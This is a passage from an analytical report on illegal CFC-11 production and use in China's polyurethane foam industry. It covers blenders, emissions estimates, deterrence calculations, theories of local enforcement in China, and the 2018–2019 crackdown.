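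CFC-11 went from the plants to traders, some of whom advertised it online, and to companies that blend foam ingredients. Workers make polyurethane foam by mixing two liquids, the "black agent", which contains isocyanate, and the "white agent", which contains polyol, the blowing agent and other additives. Larger manufacturers buy the ingredients separately, but small ones generally buy the white agent ready-made in drums. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) reports that blenders added nearly 57 per cent of the blowing agent used in China's polyurethane. A small factory could therefore use CFC-11 without knowing it.

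The three companies whose foam the laboratory tested were such blenders. Dacheng Aoyang claimed a capacity of 100 tonnes a day and hundreds of tonnes of CFC-11 in stock. Dacheng Shengshi Tianchuang claimed to make its own CFC-11 in Inner Mongolia, and Dacheng Desheng called itself by far the largest supplier in its region. Their customers used the liquids to make panels and sprayed insulation, mainly for buildings and cold stores.

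Some of the white agent may also have gone abroad. Dacheng Shengshi Tianchuang said it had exported to Mongolia and North Korea through a trader, and Dacheng Aoyang described hiding barrels in wooden crates that customs officers would not bother to open. Foam makers using these exports would have released CFC-11 outside China, which might explain part of the global increase that scientists could not trace to eastern China. The Panel reviewed customs seizures and found no sign of a large illegal trade, but customs officers rarely test blended polyols.

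### How much of the industry used it?

Perry extrapolates from the companies' statements to all of China's rigid foam. For 2015, the calculation uses these assumptions:

- China made 2.7 million tonnes of rigid polyurethane foam.
- Manufacturers used CFC-11 in 70 per cent of it.
- CFC-11 made up 10 per cent of the foam's weight.
- Sprayed foam, 11 per cent of the market, lost 25 per cent of its CFC-11 during manufacture, and other foam lost 5 per cent. The weighted average is 7.2 per cent.

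Multiplying these gives 189,000 tonnes of CFC-11 used and about 13,600 tonnes emitted. Perry's estimate of emissions for 2014–2016 averages 12,972 tonnes a year, almost exactly the global rise that Montzka and colleagues reported.

Perry's emissions figure looks convincing, but the 189,000 tonnes of CFC-11 behind it does not. The Panel estimates that worldwide use in this type of foam peaked at just under 200,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s. Making 189,000 tonnes would have taken at least 215,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, about 70 per cent of what the Panel thinks the world's dichloromethane and chloroform plants could have spared in 2016. Perry's total also leaves out leaks from the plants making the CFC-11. The Panel thinks a crude plant might lose up to 10 per cent of its output, which would add as much as 19,000 tonnes of emissions, and the figures would no longer match.

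The weakest assumption is the 70 per cent. It matches the estimate of one CFC-11 seller, Yantai Jinpei, which could hardly have surveyed the industry. If the other assumptions are right, the 7,000-tonne rise in emissions from eastern China would require CFC-11 in about 36 per cent of the country's rigid foam, or about 14 per cent if the plants making CFC-11 leaked a tenth of their output. The national share could be higher, because the monitoring stations could not detect emissions from most of China. Even so, CFC-11 was probably common in the industry but not used in most of its foam.

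Some Chinese experts doubted that the market could absorb even that much. Hu Jianxin of Peking University asked Caixin who could be using it all. Caixin assumed that a tenth of the gas escapes, so 7,000 tonnes of emissions would mean 70,000 tonnes of use, more than China's production quota of just over 60,000 tonnes for the main legal alternative. But at Chipperfield and colleagues' escape rate of 25 to 45 per cent, the same emissions would mean only 16,000 to 28,000 tonnes of use, which could fit alongside the legal market.

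### Why CFC-11 was attractive

When China phased out CFC-11, most makers of rigid foam moved to HCFC-141b, one of the HCFCs, which the treaty also requires countries to give up. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel collected these prices for the available blowing agents:

| Blowing agent | Price per tonne | Main drawback for a small foam maker |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | $2,200 (one offer) | Illegal |
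| HCFC-141b | $1,500–3,000 | Shrinking supply |
| HFCs | $8,000–11,000 | Cost |
| HFOs | $11,000–17,000 | Cost, including extra additives |

These are isolated figures from different markets, but they suggest that CFC-11 was not much cheaper than HCFC-141b until HCFC-141b became scarce. One company told the agency that HCFC-141b cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne more than CFC-11, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*.

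The restrictions on HCFC-141b were supposed to make it expensive so that factories would choose something cleaner. Shao wrote that the surging price had instead pushed some foam makers back to black-market CFC-11. The timing fits this explanation. HCFC-141b consumption in Asia and the Pacific fell from 86,103 tonnes in 2012 to 67,303 in 2013 and 50,471 in 2015, as countries began to phase it out, and CFC-11 emissions started rising in 2013.

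A factory could switch from HCFC-141b back to CFC-11 with small changes to the recipe and the same equipment. Switching to hydrocarbons, as many large manufacturers had done, was harder. Hydrocarbons are cheap but flammable, so a factory needs safety equipment that only pays for itself at high volume. The Multilateral Fund helped with conversions, but companies founded after September 2007 did not qualify. Stephen Andersen, a former US official who had advised the treaty's parties, told the New York Times that cheaper legal alternatives existed. The small manufacturers its reporters met seemed not to know about them or would not pay to convert.

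Demand for insulation was also growing. Perry mentions expanding refrigerated food storage and building codes from 2013 that required better insulation. The effect of construction is less clear, because China temporarily halted the use of polyurethane in buildings after a series of fires and then tightened its fire code in 2015. The Panel says these changes greatly reduced the use of rigid polyurethane in buildings. But they may also have encouraged the use of CFC-11, since some builders seem to have believed, wrongly, that it made foam less flammable. Several Chinese patent applications from 2017 and 2018 openly list it as an ingredient of fireproof panels.

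### The factory's choice as an inequality

A factory that cares only about money will cheat when

q × d > p × F

where q is the tonnes of blowing agent it uses in a year, d is the saving per tonne, p is the yearly probability of being caught and punished, and F is the penalty. The factory breaks even when p = qd/F, and a higher probability deters it.

Fines range from 5,000 to 1 million yuan, according to Cooling Post. At a price gap of 1,000 yuan per tonne, a workshop using 20 tonnes a year (an assumed figure) would save 20,000 yuan a year. That is four times the minimum fine, so the minimum would not deter the workshop even if inspectors caught it every year.

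The next table uses the maximum fine. The quantities are assumptions meant to represent a workshop, a medium-sized factory and a large blender. The second price gap compares CFC-11 with HCFC-141b at the top of its price range. The third compares it with the cheapest HFC, converted at 6.67 yuan to the dollar and assuming that one tonne of HFC replaces one tonne of CFC-11.

| Blowing agent used a year | HCFC-141b costs 1,000 yuan more | HCFC-141b costs 5,300 yuan more | HFC costs 38,700 yuan more |
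|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes | 2% | 11% | 77% |
| 100 tonnes | 10% | 53% | Fine too small |
| 1,000 tonnes | 100% | Fine too small | Fine too small |

Each percentage is the yearly chance of punishment needed to deter the factory. "Fine too small" means the factory would profit from cheating even if punishment were certain.

A workshop is fairly easy to deter if its owner expects the maximum fine and can still buy HCFC-141b. Deterring a large blender would take a much larger fine. 1,000 tonnes is only about a quarter of what Dacheng Aoyang would need each year at its claimed capacity, assuming 300 working days and white agent that is 13 per cent blowing agent.

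Producers had even less to fear from fines. At $2,200 a tonne, the Shandong plant's 1,102 tonnes would have sold for about 16 million yuan. Assuming a profit of only 10 per cent, the plant would have earned more than the maximum fine. China had promised the Multilateral Fund a fine of several times revenue, which would have come to tens of millions of yuan.

The inequality leaves out some penalties. Officials could also confiscate goods or close a factory, and a few producers faced criminal charges. If closure would cost the 100-tonne factory 2 million yuan (also assumed) on top of the maximum fine, the probability needed to deter it at the smallest price gap falls from 10 to 3.3 per cent. An owner like Zhang, who said he did not know that CFC-11 was harmful and had never seen an inspector, would not have made this calculation.

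### Why the chance of being caught was low

A factory is punished only if an inspector visits, finds the CFC-11 and then secures a penalty, so p is the product of three probabilities. If inspectors visit one factory in ten each year, find the gas in 30 per cent of the offending factories they visit, and punish half of those, then p = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 per cent, which is below every figure in the table. The three rates are invented, but they do not seem too pessimistic about enforcement.

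Visits were rare partly because there were so many sites. PlasticsToday puts the rigid foam industry at about 3,500 small and medium-sized firms, concentrated in Shandong, Henan, Hebei and Tianjin. The plants making CFC-11 were fewer but harder to find. Liu Le, a refrigeration expert in Shandong, told officials that many had no business registration or even a name, and that some moved regularly. Dacheng Shengshi Tianchuang, the blender that claimed to make its own gas, had a sign outside that said it was a "farming plant".

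Inspectors who visited a factory could easily miss the CFC-11. Once a blender has mixed it into the white agent, they have to analyse a sample to find it, and a false label is enough to pass it off as HCFC-141b. One factory kept a stock of HCFC-141b "just for show". Another said that local environmental officials phoned before an inspection so that it could shut down and hide its workers.

Even offenders who were caught might not be punished. Shao wrote that evidence was hard to obtain and that only a few suspects in recent cases had been punished as they deserved.

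The authorities had also lost a source of information. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that before 2004, legal CFC producers usually exposed the illegal ones because they noticed the disturbance in their market. After 2007, almost no legal CFC producers remained to complain. Makers of HCFC-141b were losing some sales to CFC-11, but their quota was shrinking and prices were rising, so they probably had little trouble selling what they made.

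Inspectors had a much shorter list of companies to check for carbon tetrachloride. It is a by-product of making dichloromethane and chloroform, and the Panel counts 29 producers of those two chemicals worldwide. The Panel regards the supply of carbon tetrachloride as a good indicator of where illegal CFC-11 production is likely. In January 2018, four months before the scientists published their discovery, China's government tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride and ordered unlicensed companies to stop selling the by-product.

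## Why local governments under-enforce national rules

Whether a foam factory was punished depended mostly on city and county governments, which paid the inspectors and influenced what they looked for. Since the 1980s political scientists have tried to explain why these governments enforce some national rules strictly and neglect others. Their theories fit CFC-11 well, but there is better evidence that officials lacked the means to find the gas than that they protected the people using it.

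### Bargaining below the top

Below the very top of China's political system, a decision often needs the agreement of several bodies, none of which has authority over the others. A ministry and a province, for example, have the same rank and can block each other, so they bargain. This idea, called fragmented authoritarianism, comes from Lieberthal and Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988), whose main cases are oil, the Three Gorges dam and other energy projects. Lieberthal restated the argument in the introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992).

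The economic reforms that began in the late 1970s worsened this fragmentation. Local governments gained money from outside the central budget and became less responsive to orders from above. Leaders also became less likely to purge or demote officials whose proposals were rejected, so officials argued harder for their organisations.

China's ministries disagreed about joining the Montreal Protocol, as Zhao and Ortolano describe in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003). The State Planning Commission opposed joining because it thought China lacked the money and technology to replace the chemicals the treaty restricted. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried about plants that had just opened. The Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join because treaty members would not buy Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs while China stayed out.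 The ministries eventually agreed that China would sign only if the treaty provided financial and technical aid. A decade later, the environment agency wanted to ratify the treaty's 1992 amendments, but the agriculture ministry and the tobacco monopoly were still delaying ratification because the amendments covered a pesticide that farmers relied on.

Bargaining continues after Beijing has made a decision. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, summarises the theory that central policy becomes more malleable as it passes through the agencies and regions that have to enforce it. Mertha adds that journalists, non-governmental organisations and officials from agencies only loosely connected to the policy had begun to take part in this process. They succeed when they describe an issue in a way that attracts allies. For example, opponents of a hydropower project at Dujiangyan, a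 2,000-year-old irrigation system, presented the dispute as a matter of protecting China's heritage rather than developing the west, which gave the Cultural Relics Bureau a legitimate reason to intervene.

The published accounts of the CFC-11 case mention no comparable coalition in China before 2018. Foreign scientists, a foreign charity and an American newspaper were mainly responsible for exposing the emissions. CFC-11 is invisible and harms no particular town, which makes it hard to campaign against locally.

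### Which orders officials obey

O'Brien and Li (1999), in *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, found that local officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, but disregarded rules against excessive levies and coercion. Compliance with those rules was harder to measure. They attribute this selective implementation to the way the Communist Party manages its officials, or cadres. Each level of government controls careers one level down, so a county leader answers to the city and not to Beijing. "Responsibility systems" also tied officials' rewards to targets, and the end of the Mao era's mass campaigns had removed a source of pressure from below.

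Maria Edin studied these targets in 12 counties in Jiangsu, Shandong and Zhejiang between 1996 and 1999, conducting about 150 interviews. Edin's *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (2003) describes contracts between township leaders and the county that ranked targets as soft, hard or "veto". Hard targets were usually economic and affected leaders' bonuses and careers. Missing a veto target cancelled out all of a leader's other achievements that year.

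One Shandong township head signed a contract with targets of 700 million yuan for industrial output, 830 million for sales and 54 million for profit. The contract also named two factory projects. Two veto targets applied nationwide, family planning and social order. In one Zhejiang county, a demonstration of more than 50 people counted as failing the social order target.

The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024) ranks growth higher than Edin did, reporting that it was often a veto target rather than a hard target. The difference may be due to place or period, but it matters little for CFC-11 because no account of the case mentions a local target for ozone-depleting chemicals.

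### One official's choice

Consider the leader of a county where a cluster of foam workshops uses CFC-11. The workshops pay tax, employ people and contribute to the output that the leader has promised. Forcing them to buy a more expensive blowing agent would put some of this at risk. A leader who thinks only of career and budget will leave them alone when

B > s × L

where B is the value to the leader of the tax, jobs and growth that enforcement would endanger, s is the chance that a superior notices the violation and acts on it, and L is what the leader would then lose.

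Suppose, using invented numbers, that the county receives a yearly score out of 100, that strict enforcement would lower the score by 2 points and that a CFC-11 scandal would lower it by 20. The county's leader can then expect a better score by leaving the workshops alone, as long as the chance that a superior will act is below 10 per cent. If Beijing made CFC-11 a veto target, so that a scandal removed all 100 points, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent. But if nobody has the equipment to detect the gas, the real chance may be below that too, and then even the heaviest penalty would not change the leader's decision.

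A superior who notices lax enforcement must also want to act on it. A city government benefits from growth in its counties, and its leaders have their own targets to meet. O'Brien's *How Authoritarian Rule Works* (2009), a commentary on work by the sociologist Xueguang Zhou, describes open and institutionalised collusion between officials and their immediate supervisors, who form alliances to cope with frequent inspections from higher levels. A county leader may therefore have more to fear from an inspector sent by Beijing than from the city government, even though the city government is better placed to know what is going on.

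For most of this period, the county funded the environment bureau and largely controlled the choice of its director, so the bureau could not easily resist a leader who preferred to leave the workshops alone. Edin found a similar arrangement one level lower, where township leaders had taken over from county agencies in evaluating the staff of township departments. Bonuses also gave ordinary officials a stake in local business. In a middling southern Jiangsu township, every state official received a bonus of 4,600 yuan in 1995. Townships paid such bonuses from their own funds, including income from township enterprises. This was two decades before the CFC-11 emissions, and the ownership of local firms has changed a great deal since. But it shows how local protectionism, the shielding of local firms from national rules for the sake of revenue, jobs or growth, can arise without bribery.

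Most pollution creates some local pressure to enforce the rules. Black smoke or a poisoned river brings complaints, and a protest can damage a leader's score on social order. CFC-11 is invisible, and its harm is spread over the whole world. A county of 500,000 people would receive roughly one fifteen-thousandth of the benefit from its own enforcement, in line with its share of the world's population, but would bear most of the local cost. Waste from illegal CFC-11 plants could cause local harm, but a workshop that only blew foam gave its neighbours little reason to complain about damage to the ozone layer.

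### Does growth win promotion?

Some economists and political scientists think officials care about growth mainly because they compete for promotion. In a promotion tournament, superiors compare officials of the same rank and advance those whose areas have grown fastest. Meeting the growth target is then not enough, because a rival may exceed it. This gives local leaders a reason not to enforce rules against any factory that adds to output.

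In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) studied the careers of top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

Later research has given less support to the link between growth and promotion. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) examined rankings at the party congresses of the reform period and found "no evidence that strong growth performance was rewarded" with higher rank (quoted in Good Authority's *How to get ahead in China's Communist Party*). Education, the revenue a province collected and ties to top leaders mattered much more. *Meritocracy or Patronage*, a study of provincial-level officials between 1978 and 2020, also found that economic performance did not improve their chances of promotion, but having worked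 with central leaders did.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2013) found that growth was correlated with promotion for provincial leaders in 1993–2009, and more strongly for those who had previously worked with top politicians. Patrons might use growth to choose among their clients, and growth might matter less for officials without a patron.

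Most of this evidence concerns officials far above the level responsible for inspecting foam factories. A literature summary in *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) describes the evidence that growth affects careers as more robust at lower levels, though the effect is not always a promotion. But in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), Michael Wiebe reports no correlation between growth and promotion among leaders of prefectures, the level directly above counties. Wiebe also reanalysed three earlier papers on the subject.

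The promotion tournament is therefore doubtful as a general account of Chinese officials' careers, but weak enforcement can be explained without it. County governments need revenue whether or not growth brings promotion, and the finding that revenue collection helped officials' careers suggests another reason for them to protect taxpayers. Officials may also pursue growth because they believe it leads to promotion, even if the statistics don't support that belief.

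### Unwilling, unable or unaware

Officials may fail to enforce a rule because they do not want to, because they cannot, or because they do not know that anyone is breaking it. The emissions look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. An inspector who cannot tell CFC-11 from HCFC-141b needs a gas detector, and threatening to dismiss him will not help. The detector is of little use, though, if the official using it wants the factory to stay open.

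**Incapacity** is the best documented of the three. Yang finds that regulators were unprepared for a return of CFC-11, and China's own delegation told the treaty's members in November 2018 that its monitoring system for ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak". Ministry inspection guidelines followed in 2020 and a technical standard for detecting the substances in industrial chemicals in 2021. In September 2019 the ministry also issued an opinion clarifying that the offence of producing without a permit covered chemicals that China had already phased out. Officials had apparently been unsure how the offence applied to a chemical for which nobody could obtain a permit.

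Local authorities still had little detection equipment after the scandal. According to China's State Council, by September 2019 the environment ministry had sent them 20 sets of portable detectors and planned to send another 30 by the end of the year. Fifty sets would be one for every 70 of the country's roughly 3,500 small and medium-sized rigid foam makers.

Beijing's choices caused some of this incapacity. Yang argues that it was not cost-effective to police thousands of foam firms as strictly as the few legal chemical producers. Lighter policing was reasonable while regulators thought CFC-11 was gone for good, but it left the most scattered part of the industry with the weakest supervision.

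Beijing had neglected local enforcement before. Zhao and Ortolano report that until 1997 the national environment agency ran the ozone programme with the industrial ministries and left out the local environment bureaus. The agency said this simplified procedures, but some bureaus suspected it wanted to keep control of the Multilateral Fund's money. The ministries' data arrived late and were often inaccurate, partly because a ministry could get more money by overstating CFC use. The agency could not check the figures without the bureaus. In 1996 China's production of ozone-depleting substances exceeded its voluntary target by 94 per cent.

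The agency then made the bureaus responsible for data, enforcement and project management, and China met the treaty's 1999 freeze on CFCs. Zhao and Ortolano credit the bureaus' involvement, better administration, and the new system of quotas and competitive bids, so it is hard to say how much the bureaus contributed. Their experience suggests that local government can help enforcement as well as obstruct it, since Beijing depended on the bureaus for information even though county leaders could restrain them.

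Ignorance also played a part, though more among factory owners than among officials. In the 1990s, more than 1,000 small foam makers received no money from the Fund, and many had not heard of it or of the requirement to reduce CFCs. Zhang Wenbo, the Shandong refrigerator maker, claimed similar ignorance two decades later. Official statistics may also have been falsely reassuring. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) quotes an industry association's calculation that sales of legal blowing agents in 2011–2017 matched polyurethane foam output, which the association said ruled out any "marked consumption of CFC-11". The association was defending its industry, and comparing two national totals can reveal a gap only if it is larger than the errors in both.

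Some officials knew about the illegal CFC-11 production. A Shandong environment office wrote about it in 2016, and the provincial official Shao Changying did so a year later. Ignorance therefore cannot explain why the trade continued in Shandong after 2016, though officials may not have known how much of the gas was reaching the air.

There is little evidence that local governments were **unwilling** to enforce the rules. The most direct is one company's claim that local officials phoned before inspections. If true, this suggests protection, but the company was talking to people it thought were customers and had reason to reassure them. Yang's study reports no case of officials shielding CFC-11 makers. Shao complained that punishment was lenient, but also that evidence was hard to obtain, which suggests incapacity.

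Officials who shield a firm rarely record it, so a lack of proof does not show that protection was rare. Protection is most plausible in a place like Xingfu, the Shandong town full of refrigeration firms, where a strict ban could have hurt much of the local economy. A county leader would have had little reason to protect a single workshop using 20 tonnes of blowing agent a year. Neglect more likely explains why such a workshop escaped enforcement, since inspectors had other work and nobody was asking about CFC-11.

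A county that is unwilling to enforce a rule can leave its environment bureau with too few staff to do so, without ordering it to ignore a factory. For CFC-11, however, the test methods and inspection guidelines were missing at the national level, and county leaders could not have supplied them. The theory of local protectionism explains why counties would have had little reason to ask for these tools, but it does not show that they would have refused to use them.

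### When Beijing cares enough

Some scholars doubt that Beijing has much trouble controlling its local officials. Edin argues that the party's control over them increased during the reforms, partly because it moved leaders between posts and areas and gave successful ones additional positions at a higher level. In one Zhejiang county with 12 townships, only one party secretary and none of the mayors came from the township they governed. Edin concludes that the Chinese state can be "selectively effective", meaning that it can carry out its priority policies and control the leaders and areas that matter most to it.

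Beijing repeatedly told local governments to stop overcharging peasants, but they continued. O'Brien and Li argue that local officials could evade supervision because overcharging was hard to measure. Edin replies that Beijing had given economic growth a higher priority and that local governments needed the peasants' money to meet their other targets, which would mean the officials were obeying Beijing's real preferences.

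Decentralisation can also be a deliberate way of governing. Lieberthal notes that China's leaders chose to pass decisions downwards as part of the reforms, and that hardly anyone questioned their right to redistribute power again. O'Brien argues that the system could not function if local officials carried out every instruction. Leaders issue more orders than anyone could obey, expect some to lapse, and occasionally apply pressure meant to limit collusion without ending it. Local discretion gives them growth and workable solutions, but it also makes enforcement uneven.

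Much of this applies to CFC-11. The ozone programme improved in the late 1990s after Beijing changed how it managed the programme, when payments from the Multilateral Fund depended on results. Once the legal plants had closed, CFC-11 no longer seemed to need attention. The neglect that followed is consistent with a capable government that had other priorities.

The claim that Beijing prevails when it cares enough is hard to test, because any failure can be taken as proof that it did not care. The claim needs separate evidence that Beijing cared, such as a veto target, a budget or a dismissal. Edin also concedes that the target system cannot handle more than a few priorities at once, especially when they conflict. A promise to foreign governments would have to remain one of those few for as long as the treaty lasted.

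Xi Jinping has tightened central control since becoming party leader in 2012, so studies from the 1990s may not fully apply to the years of the CFC-11 emissions. Wang (2018), in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era*, argues that the old ranking of soft, hard and veto targets no longer explains how officials behave. According to an essay from the Japan Forum on International Relations, some scholars think Xi's reforms expose the limits of the fragmented authoritarianism model, while others would replace it altogether. *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024), published by the American research institute FPRI, finds that the reforms have increased coordination and compliance, but that officials now swing between excessive zeal and paralysis and rely too heavily on quantifiable targets.

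CFC-11 emissions rose during Xi's first five-year term, so tighter central control did not prevent the violation. Stronger pressure works best on what superiors can see. They can count births, and they will hear about a large street protest. But finding CFC-11 in a drum of white agent takes a laboratory test that few local bureaus could perform.

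## The 2018–2019 crackdown and what it achieved

China's environment ministry responded to the discovery with raids, two national inspection campaigns and new controls on carbon tetrachloride. By 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen by about two thirds. However, the inspectors found very little of the gas, and some of the decline seems to have begun before the inspections did.

### From denial to raids

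The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) gave the Chinese authorities the names of ten companies in June 2018 and nine more on 6 July, a few days before the treaty's members met. According to Yang, Japan's delegate warned at the meeting that it might be difficult to keep supporting the Multilateral Fund at its current level if recipient countries were still producing CFC-11. China had received more from the Fund than any other country. China's delegation denounced the EIA's report and urged the other governments to condemn its publication.

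In August the Chinese embassy in London described the first results in a letter to the Guardian. According to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the embassy said inspectors had found no CFCs at 12 of the 19 firms, had detected CFC-11 at one and were still investigating the other six. EIA's researchers had heard 18 companies admit to using CFC-11.

The ministry had more success with hidden chemical plants. China's government described three of them in a submission to the treaty's members, circulated as UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019):

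| Site | Date | Where the plant was | Carbon tetrachloride on site | CFC-11 on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dandong, Liaoning | July 2018 | Behind a seafood workshop | 145 tonnes | None reported |
| Mengzhou, Henan | July 2018 | In a machinery firm's idle plant | 32.6 tonnes | 29.9 tonnes |
| Bo'ai, Henan | May 2019 | In a resin maker's idle workshop | About 70 tonnes | 13 tonnes |

The authorities dismantled the first two plants and destroyed the chemicals at all three. By October 2019 no court had reached a verdict in any of the cases, and the police were still looking for some of the suspects.

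### Two campaigns among the foam makers

From August to October 2018 the ministry ran a campaign in every province. Inspectors visited 1,172 enterprises and used portable detectors to test products from 394 blenders and foam makers. After laboratory retests, the authorities fined six firms a total of 1.4 million yuan for using CFC-11, an average of about 233,000 yuan each. Hou (2019), in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*, reports that inspectors found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten firms, so four apparently escaped a fine.

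Inspectors found CFC-11 in use at ten of the 394 firms they tested, or 2.5 per cent. The rise in eastern China's emissions implies that between 14 and 36 per cent of the country's rigid foam contained CFC-11. If the same share of the tested firms had been using it, inspectors should have found 55 to 142 of them. Users may have been fewer and larger than this comparison assumes, and they had also had months of warning.

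For the second campaign, from June to August 2019, the ministry sent its own officers to 11 provinces and municipalities to work alongside local staff. They visited 656 blenders and foam makers and tested products from 322. They sent suspicious samples from 37 firms, or 11.5 per cent of those tested, to a laboratory. The campaign covered the provinces where cheating was most likely, and the laboratories had not finished their retests when China reported the results. But even if half of the 37 were false positives, inspectors would still have found CFC-11 at more than twice the 2018 rate, a year after the scandal broke, so the first campaign probably missed many users.

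Meanwhile, the ministry was sending portable detectors to local authorities. It had set up six regional laboratories, each with at least three specialist staff, and was building two more in Hebei and Henan. Four workshops had trained 370 local officers.

Ten makers of HCFC-22, a legal refrigerant, also opened a hotline and offered 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for information about illegal production, sale or use. The top reward was twice the average fine in the 2018 campaign. The hotline may have replaced some of the information that legal CFC producers used to supply.

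### The company that kept buying

Minghe, a company in Deqing county, Zhejiang, made the blended liquids that other firms use to produce insulation. According to InforMEA's *被告单位德清明禾保温材料有限公司、被告人祁尔明污染环境案*, a summary of the court judgment, the company bought 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 between August 2017 and June 2019, so it kept buying throughout the 2018 campaign. Inspectors either did not visit Minghe that autumn or visited and missed what it was doing.

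The ministry caught the company in the 2019 campaign. In April 2020 the county court fined it 700,000 yuan and sentenced its legal representative, Qi Erming, to ten months in prison and a fine of 50,000 yuan. This was China's first criminal conviction for pollution caused by illegally using an ozone-depleting substance. *Exec gets prison for banned chemical* (Hou, 2020) adds that the company forfeited more than 1.4 million yuan in profits and that police arrested four suppliers from Shandong, Henan and Jiangsu.

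The forfeited profit was about 1,650 yuan per tonne of CFC-11, which is within the range of price gaps between CFC-11 and its main legal alternative. Minghe gained 1.4 million yuan by cheating and lost 2.15 million when it was caught, counting Qi's fine. Considering money alone, a firm facing those figures would profit on average unless its chance of being caught over the whole period exceeded 65 per cent. The prison sentence probably frightened other owners more than the financial penalties did.

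The court counted only 3.05 tonnes of emissions, which escaped while Minghe was mixing its liquids. Foam makers lose 4 to 25 per cent of their CFC-11 during manufacture, so Minghe's customers would have released a further 34 to 212 of the 849.5 tonnes. Most of the rest would still be in walls and cold stores.

Minghe bought an average of about 440 tonnes a year. The central estimate of illegal production for eastern China is 118,000 tonnes over 2013–2018, or just under 20,000 tonnes a year. About 45 blenders of Minghe's size could have used that much each year. An inspector with a good list of large blenders might have stopped much of the trade without visiting thousands of foam workshops.

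### Going after the raw material

The ministry most closely supervised carbon tetrachloride, which every CFC-11 producer needs. Only 16 enterprises in China generated it as a by-product. From June 2019 the ministry stationed teams at all of them, and by the end of September it had sent 320 people in seven two-week rounds, or about three per plant at a time. The teams were on site every day, including holidays.

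The teams followed the chemical from crude output through purification, storage and conversion to sale. Their task resembled an audit, because over any period the quantities should balance:

carbon tetrachloride generated = used on site + sold to approved buyers + destroyed + lost as residue or emissions + increase in stock

If the right-hand side is smaller, some of the chemical is unaccounted for. The left-hand side is hard to establish because an operator can vary the by-product from about 5 to 15 per cent of output. For example, a plant making an assumed 200,000 tonnes of dichloromethane and chloroform a year could generate 30,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. It could declare 10,000 tonnes, which would look normal, and sell the other 20,000, enough to make at least 16,000 tonnes of CFC-11.

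To prevent this, the ministry required each plant to install equipment that measures the by-product as it is made and reports the amount online. Seven of the 16 plants had done so by the end of September 2019, and monitoring became compulsory for all 16 in 2020.

Foam makers are harder to police than carbon tetrachloride plants. There are about 3,500 small and medium-sized rigid foam firms, and an inspector who clears one learns nothing about the next. A firm can also use up its CFC-11 before inspectors arrive. The carbon tetrachloride plants are large, registered and unable to move, and one diverted shipment can supply many workshops. The roughly 48 people on duty at any time could watch every plant in the country, but if assigned to the foam industry, each would have had to cover about 73 firms.

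Feedstock control also has gaps. A legal buyer can resell carbon tetrachloride after it leaves the plant, and supervision at the source does not affect CFC-11 already in storage. The Chinese government's 2025 national plan extends controls further along the supply chain by requiring quota licences for producers that sell carbon tetrachloride as a raw material. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride itself have remained a problem.

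### Heavier penalties, four years late

Enforcement before the scandal had been sparse. Hou reports that from 2010 to mid-2018 the authorities uncovered 24 cases of illegal manufacture of ozone-depleting substances, 44 of illegal use and five of illegal sale, or fewer than nine cases a year nationwide. Only 14 of the 73 cases involved CFC-11, and the authorities seized 84 tonnes of it. The illegal Shandong plant that operated in 2011–2012 had made 13 times as much in one year.

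The ministry began revising the national regulation in August 2019 and expected to finish in 2020. But the premier's signing of the revision was not announced until January 2024, according to Xinhua's *China revises rules on management of ozone-depleting substances* (2024), and the revision took effect that March. IGSD, an American environmental policy group, reports in *China Issues Amended Regulation to Strengthen Its HFC Phasedown* that the fine for producing without a quota rose from 1 million yuan to as much as 5 million. Companies that make, use or generate large quantities of the regulated substances must also install automatic monitors connected to the government's system, according to a separate briefing by IGSD (2024).

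The new maximum fine would deter the Shandong plant, with its assumed profit of 1.6 million yuan a year, if the yearly chance of punishment exceeded about 32 per cent. This maximum is a real improvement but still far below the fine of several times revenue that China had promised the Multilateral Fund.

### Forty-three tonnes

The authorities seized 42.9 tonnes of CFC-11 at the three hidden plants, equal to about four to fifteen hours of unreported production worldwide at the 2013–2018 average rate. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates that rate at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year.

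That comparison is a little unfair to the inspectors, because a plant that sells quickly keeps little stock. The 248 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride at the three sites would have made about 200 more tonnes of CFC-11. If the 29.9 tonnes at Mengzhou were a week's output, the plant could have made about 1,550 tonnes a year. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's upper figure for a crude plant is 2,000 tonnes a year, so three of them might have produced 6,000, still less than a quarter of the lowest global estimate.

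Some of the missing production may have been abroad, and the global estimates may be too high, as Liu and colleagues argue. Other plants may have closed as soon as newspapers reported the story. Inspectors may also have missed plants that were still running. Yang takes the small size of the three sites as a sign that CFC production did not return on a wide scale. This seems too generous, since inspectors who are bad at finding hidden plants would also report only a few small ones.

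In May 2019 a ministry centre went further than Yang, telling Hou that significant consumption of CFC-11 in China was "impossible" and citing the 2018 campaign and the industry association's sales figures. The second campaign, with its 37 suspect firms, began the following month.

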